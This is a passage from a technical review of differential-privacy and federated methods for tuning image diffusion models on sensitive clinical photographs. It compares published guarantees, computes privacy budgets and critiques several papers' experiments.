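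Uschmann and colleagues cite this judgment to support their filter because it treats identifiability as relative to the circumstances, and the filter's settings can be adjusted to suit them. The argument works reasonably well for screened images sent to one hospital under contract, but it is weaker for anything posted online, where the possible recipients include an insurer that holds a patient's photograph. A 97% detection rate on rotated and cropped photographs is also weak evidence that the remaining likelihood of identification is insignificant.

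The tuned model needs its own assessment, because the opinion covers extraction from the model as well as its outputs. Once a model is public, a clinic that hasn't tried attacks such as FineXtract and LoFIT on its own model would struggle to argue that they are not reasonably likely.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-based test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, so a clinic should check the wording in force before it relies on the judgment. A looser definition could help when a clinic sends images to a recipient who has nothing to compare them with. It would make less difference for a public model, because anyone with a patient's photograph can test the model.

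## Tuning with a differential privacy guarantee

A clinic learns little about other attacks by attacking its own model, or by training it against a simulated attacker as SMP-LoRA does. Differential privacy covers all attacks, but it usually requires extra noise that makes the images worse. In *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees*, Patel, Zhang and Wang (2025) try to avoid some of this extra noise by relying on the noise that diffusion models already use.

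### Splitting the denoising between client and server

The method splits the noising process at a chosen step t₀. Each client trains a private denoiser, which it never shares, to turn images noised up to step t₀ into clean ones. The client then noises each of its images once to step t₀ and uploads the results. The server trains a shared denoiser on the uploads from all clients, so that it learns to turn pure noise into partly noised images. To generate a picture, a client takes a sample from the shared model and finishes denoising it with its private one.

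The split relies on broad features surviving more noise than fine detail does. For the dermatology clinic, the shared model might learn that a lesion is a dark patch on lighter skin, while the private model supplies the texture and border.

### Why the noise gives a guarantee

Adding normally distributed noise to a result before releasing it is called the Gaussian mechanism. Suppose an attacker knows that a client uploaded one of two images and wants to know which. The noising formula scales both images by √ᾱ and adds noise with standard deviation √(1−ᾱ) in every direction. Only the direction from one image to the other helps the attacker. Along it, the upload is a draw from one of two bell curves, whose centres are μ standard deviations apart:

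μ = D · √ᾱ / √(1−ᾱ) = D · √(signal-to-noise ratio)

D is the distance between the two images. At μ = 0 the curves coincide, so the attacker can only guess, while at μ = 10 the curves hardly overlap. No test with a 1% false-positive rate can have a true-positive rate above Φ(μ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

The exact conversion to a privacy budget ε and failure allowance δ is

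δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Patel and colleagues use a slightly looser formula, which amounts to ε = μ²/2 + μ√(2 ln(1/δ)). They set D to the largest possible distance between two images, which is twice the greatest length an image can have. A later t₀ means a lower signal-to-noise ratio and therefore a smaller ε. Nothing the server does with the upload can weaken the guarantee, so it also covers the shared denoiser.

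The noise protects an image only if the noise itself stays secret. Ordinary diffusion training uses the exact noise as the denoiser's target, and anyone who has both the noise and the noised image can subtract the noise to recover the original. Patel and colleagues raise this objection to dp-promise, an earlier method that also relies on diffusion noise for privacy. In their method, the server never receives the noise the client added.

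### A guarantee for a pixel or for a picture

For handwritten digits and t₀ = 400 out of 1,000 steps, Patel and colleagues calculate ε = 95 for a whole image and 5.2 for a single pixel, both at δ = 10⁻⁵. They argue that clients often need to protect only certain pixels, and that even a two-digit ε stops many strong membership attacks in practice. But ε = 95 corresponds to a μ of almost 10, so the theorem guarantees practically no protection for a whole image.

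Their main experiment uses CIFAR-10, with t₀ = 100 and a reported ε of 45 "for each pixel". That ε covers one colour value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Applying the same formula to the whole image gives an ε of about 55,000 (an independent calculation, like the others below that aren't credited to a paper). To bring ε down to 10, the client would have to add noise to its images up to about step 890. The shared model would then handle only the last 110 steps, and each client would have to learn nearly everything else from its own images, which collaboration was supposed to avoid.

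The experiment had two clients, each with 5,000 images from one group of categories and 50 from the other. The table gives FID for the client with mostly vehicle images, and the accuracy of a small classifier trained on 8,000 synthetic images.

| Training method | FID, vehicles | FID, animals | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model on the pooled images | 15.61 | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Each client alone | 16.60 | 23.67 | 55.0% |
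| Split model, t₀ = 100 | 14.75 | 17.31 | 57.7% |

The split model helps most with the animals, of which this client has few images, and does almost as well as the pooled model. Both fall about equally short of the 71.6% reached by a classifier trained on real images, so privacy isn't the cause of the gap. However, these results come from a setting with no useful privacy guarantee for a whole image. Patel and colleagues expect quality to fall as t₀ rises but don't measure by how much, and they leave tests with actual attacks to future work.

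The guarantee also covers only the shared model, so it would not extend to finished pictures that the clinic published. Every finished picture passes through the client's private denoiser, which was trained on clean images and could copy them.

### What Stable Diffusion's last step would guarantee

The same arithmetic shows how much protection FedBiP's noised latents could offer. Two unrelated latents of 16,384 numbers with unit variance are about √(2 × 16,384) ≈ 181 apart. The table assumes that distance and one unblended upload per photograph.

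| Noise schedule | Signal-to-noise ratio at the last step | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.00468 | 12.4 | 129 | Practically 100% |
| Ho and colleagues | 0.0000404 | 1.15 | 5.2 | 12% |
| Lin and colleagues, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Stable Diffusion's schedule gives a very weak guarantee. The schedule from Ho and colleagues would give a meaningful one, and μ is a better measure of it than ε. A guarantee of ε = 5.2 alone would allow an attack to identify every training image at a 1% false-positive rate, but by the Gaussian calculation, no attack can identify more than 12% at that rate. Rescaling the schedule to end in pure noise gives perfect privacy because the upload then contains no information about the image.

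Neither non-zero row is a guarantee yet, because 181 is only a typical distance and differential privacy has to hold for any two images, including unusual ones. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* that latent diffusion models don't bound their latents. The client can add a bound by clipping, which scales any latent longer than a fixed length R down to that length. With R = 128, two latents can be at most 256 apart. On the schedule from Ho and colleagues, that raises μ to 1.63 and ε to 7.8.

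The client must also count how often it uses each photograph. Uploading k versions of a photograph, each with fresh noise, multiplies μ by √k, so ten latents per photograph would raise ε from 5.2 to about 21. Blending makes uses harder to count. Each photograph has less weight in a blend, but FedBiP picks partners at random and doesn't limit how many blends one photograph can enter.

### Adding noise to the gradients

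Most private training uses DP-SGD. At each training step, the client computes a separate gradient for every image in the batch, scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, adds the gradients up and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Each step is one use of the Gaussian mechanism, and an accounting formula combines the privacy losses from all steps into a total ε. Unlike the split model, DP-SGD gives a guarantee that covers the finished weights and every image made with them.

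Mendieta and colleagues applied this to one-shot federated learning. In FedDiff, each of ten clients trains a small diffusion model with 5.8 million weights from scratch and sends it to the server, which uses all ten models to generate images and trains a classifier on those images. The clients had very uneven mixes of categories. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Privacy budget ε for each client | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Tissue (PathMNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
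|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 86.8 | 70.6 | 56.6 |
| 50 | 75.9 | 55.0 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 73.4 | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 65.5 | 44.4 | 21.5 |

Even the loosest privacy budget, ε = 50, lowers accuracy by 11 to 24 points, and tightening it to ε = 1 lowers accuracy by another 10 to 11. A client that accepts the first loss might reasonably choose a strict budget, then. At ε = 10, discarding the generated images whose frequency content is least like the client's recovers more than 3.5 points on PathMNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. To do this, the server needs the average frequency content of the client's images, which the client also protects with noise.

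Mendieta and colleagues also looked for copies of training images at ε = 50. They generated five times as many images as each training set contained, and counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than half its average distance to the 50 nearest. None were copies by this measure, and even the closest pairs were about 30% above the limit.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the noise prevented copying. They don't report the same search on models trained without noise, and they note that such small models are less likely to memorise images anyway.

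### Adding noise to sums of latents

A client can avoid training altogether. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) have each client use a public autoencoder to compress each 64 × 64 image to a latent of 128 numbers. The client clips each latent to length R, then computes the sum of the latents, the sum of their pairwise products and the number of images for every category. Secure aggregation adds these up across clients, so the server sees only the totals.

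The server then adds Gaussian noise to both sums. Replacing one image can shift the sum of latents by at most 2R and the sum of products by at most 2R², and these bounds determine how much noise the server adds to each. Dividing by the number of images gives an average and a spread for the category. The server draws new latents from a normal distribution with that average and spread and decodes them into pictures.

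Summing uses the noise much more efficiently than noising each image separately, because the signal shared by the images in a category grows with their number while the noise needed to hide any one of them stays the same. The table compares this method with private LoRA tuning at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, again by the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic images.

| Method | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | Blood cells (BloodMNIST) |
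|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private LoRA, all images in one place | 84.6 | 35.2 | 58.4 | 80.1 |
| Private LoRA, separately at 20 clients | 31.6 | 9.2 | 22.2 | 19.8 |
| Noised sums from 20 clients | 80.7 | 29.3 | 61.1 | 74.8 |

Private LoRA works well on the whole collection but performs very poorly when each client tunes alone. On BloodMNIST, a client has about 600 images on average, twice as many as the clinic has, and the resulting classifier is only slightly better than guessing among eight cell types. Splitting the images among clients barely worsens the results from the noised sums, because the totals stay the same.

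On ImageNette, a set of everyday photographs, accuracy was about 62% at ε = 10 and only 25% at ε = 1. The method depends on very compact latents. When Hoefler and colleagues used 512 numbers per image instead of 128, accuracy on EuroSAT fell from about 81% to 59%. The method would do far worse with Stable Diffusion's latents, because their 16,384 numbers have 268 million pairwise products, and noise must be added to all of them. The pictures it generates are also blurry, which matters less for classifying satellite images than it might for telling a dermatofibroma from a melanoma.

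Rare conditions benefit least. The noise in a category's average is inversely proportional to the number of images, so with two dermatofibromas it would be nearly 500 times as strong as in ImageNette's categories of about 950 images. Because the server adds the noise, the guarantee protects patients from people who receive the synthetic images but not from the server. If only one hospital has any dermatofibromas, the total for that category is that hospital's sum.

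### Private LoRA with tens of thousands of images

LoRA models tuned on large collections can be both private and useful, although Yao concluded in 2024 that no defence achieved both. Tsai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, trained a latent diffusion model on public ImageNet photographs and then tuned LoRA matrices on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. A classifier trained on the generated images reached 67.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 74.0% at ε = 10, compared with 79.9% for LoRA without noise.

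Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) had much less success with the same approach on Stable Diffusion v1.5 in *DP-SAPF*. At ε = 10, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.3%, barely above chance. DP-SGD adds equally strong noise to the gradient of every parameter being trained, and in some layers the gradient is so small that the noise obscures it. Not tuning the attention layers in the middle of the denoiser raised accuracy to 69.7%.

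The privacy guarantee doesn't cover choosing layers by trial and error on private images, because each trial reveals something about the images. DP-SAPF chooses privately by computing the average clipped gradient for each attention matrix once, adding noise, and tuning only the matrices with the largest noisy gradients. At ε = 10, this selection uses 0.17% of the privacy budget. The table gives percentage accuracy with Stable Diffusion v1.5.

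| Private images | Training images | Standard private LoRA, ε = 10 | DP-SAPF, ε = 10 | DP-SAPF, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 13.3 | 74.6 | 73.1 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Faces, labelled by gender | 162,770 | 66.3 | 90.2 | 84.2 |
| Tissue, with or without tumour | 302,436 | 62.1 | 79.9 | 72.5 |

Much of the gain may not require the private selection step. When Gong and colleagues tuned only the query matrices in cross-attention, ordinary private LoRA reached 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 85.8% on faces. The retinal result is weak at any privacy budget, since guessing among the four categories gives 25%. These collections are 150 to 1,000 times as large as the clinic's, so even the good results are little evidence of how well tuning on 300 photographs would work.

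### Private tuning with a few images

With very few images, DP-SGD learns almost nothing. When Miao and colleagues tuned rank-1 LoRA adapters on four to six photographs of an object, DINO similarity to the real object was 0.149 at ε = 10 and only 0.179 at ε = 50. For concept vectors trained on 12 photographs of a celebrity, a face-recognition score stayed between 0.002 and 0.004 at every privacy budget, so the generated faces bore almost no resemblance to the person.

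The proposed method trains without noise, then adds noise once to the finished adapter or vector. It retrains 96 times on random resamples of the private images, measures how much the result varies in each direction, and sets the noise in each direction accordingly. At a claimed privacy level equal to ε = 10, this raised object similarity to 0.352 and the face score to 0.103. A classifier trained on synthetic blood cell images improved from 14.1% to 26.4%.

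The guarantee uses PAC privacy, though, which limits how much an attacker can learn on average over possible datasets, while differential privacy limits it in the worst case. Miao and colleagues match the two guarantees when both allow the same increase in an attacker's chance of reconstructing an image. At their equivalent of ε = 10, that chance could rise from 1 in 22,000 to near certainty, so neither guarantees much protection.

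Their algorithm also does not match their theorem, which assumes that the true variation is known. The 96 training runs can differ in at most 95 of a concept vector's 768 directions, and the algorithm as published adds no noise in the others. The DP-SGD baseline also looks weak. It scored 14.1% on blood cells, while Hoefler and colleagues measured 80.1% for private LoRA at the same ε. Miao and colleagues used batches of eight images, which leaves little signal in each noisy sum.

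Peetathawatchai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Noisy Aggregated Embeddings*, take an approach closer to the noised sums. They train a separate concept vector on each image, scale each vector to length 1, average them and add noise. Replacing one of n images moves the average by at most 2/n. Averaging only a small random subset of the vectors strengthens the guarantee, because any given image may not have been used.

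They tested this on 158 works by one artist and 47 Olympic pictograms. Averaging four vectors at ε = 1 reproduced the artist's style about as well as an ordinary concept vector did. The distance between generated and real images was 0.025, compared with 0.031 for the ordinary vector and 0.065 with no adaptation. A survey asked 25 people to compare images made from averages of eight vectors, with and without noise. For the artwork, 8 preferred the noise-free version, 5 preferred the private version and 12 were unsure. For the pictograms, 15 preferred the noise-free version and 4 preferred the private one. Training a single concept vector with DP-SGD produced nothing useful, even at ε = 20.

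Peetathawatchai and colleagues set δ = 1/n, which is too large, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen artwork in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and that δ. Their results are also puzzling given the noise levels their formulas imply. At ε = 1 with four vectors, the noise should be about six times as long as the average it is added to, yet the generated images still showed the style. At ε = 5 with all 158 vectors, the noise should be less than a quarter of the average's maximum length, yet the distance to the real artwork rose from 0.044 to 0.080. A client should check the noise calculation before relying on this method.

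### What the guarantee leaves out

Record-level privacy protects each image but not what the images have in common. Peetathawatchai and colleagues say that their method protects each artwork but not the artist's style, which the method is meant to reproduce. Features shared across a clinic's photographs are likewise unprotected, however small ε is.

The definition of a record can also leave some personal facts unprotected. Patel and colleagues treat labels as public. Hoefler and colleagues compare datasets in which one image replaces another from the same category, so the server can use exact category counts. Someone who knew every other patient's diagnosis could subtract those from the counts to work out the last one. Hoefler and colleagues also describe a way to protect the counts, but their main results don't include it.

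A patient with several photographs loses some protection, and how much depends on the method. If the client noises and uploads each photograph separately, six photographs multiply μ by √6, or about 2.4. In a noised sum, all six can shift the total in the same direction, which multiplies μ by six. A hospital can fix this by clipping each patient's total contribution, but the result is noisier.

The guarantee also covers only the private tuning. If a patient's photograph was already among the web images used to train Stable Diffusion, adding noise during the clinic's tuning does not remove it.

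A client could get stronger protection by treating its whole collection as one record, which would also hide its style and its mix of diagnoses. This can work when a server combines many clients to learn only what they have in common. A model tuned for a single clinic could no longer match the local data, because its output would have to look much the same whichever clinic's photographs were used.
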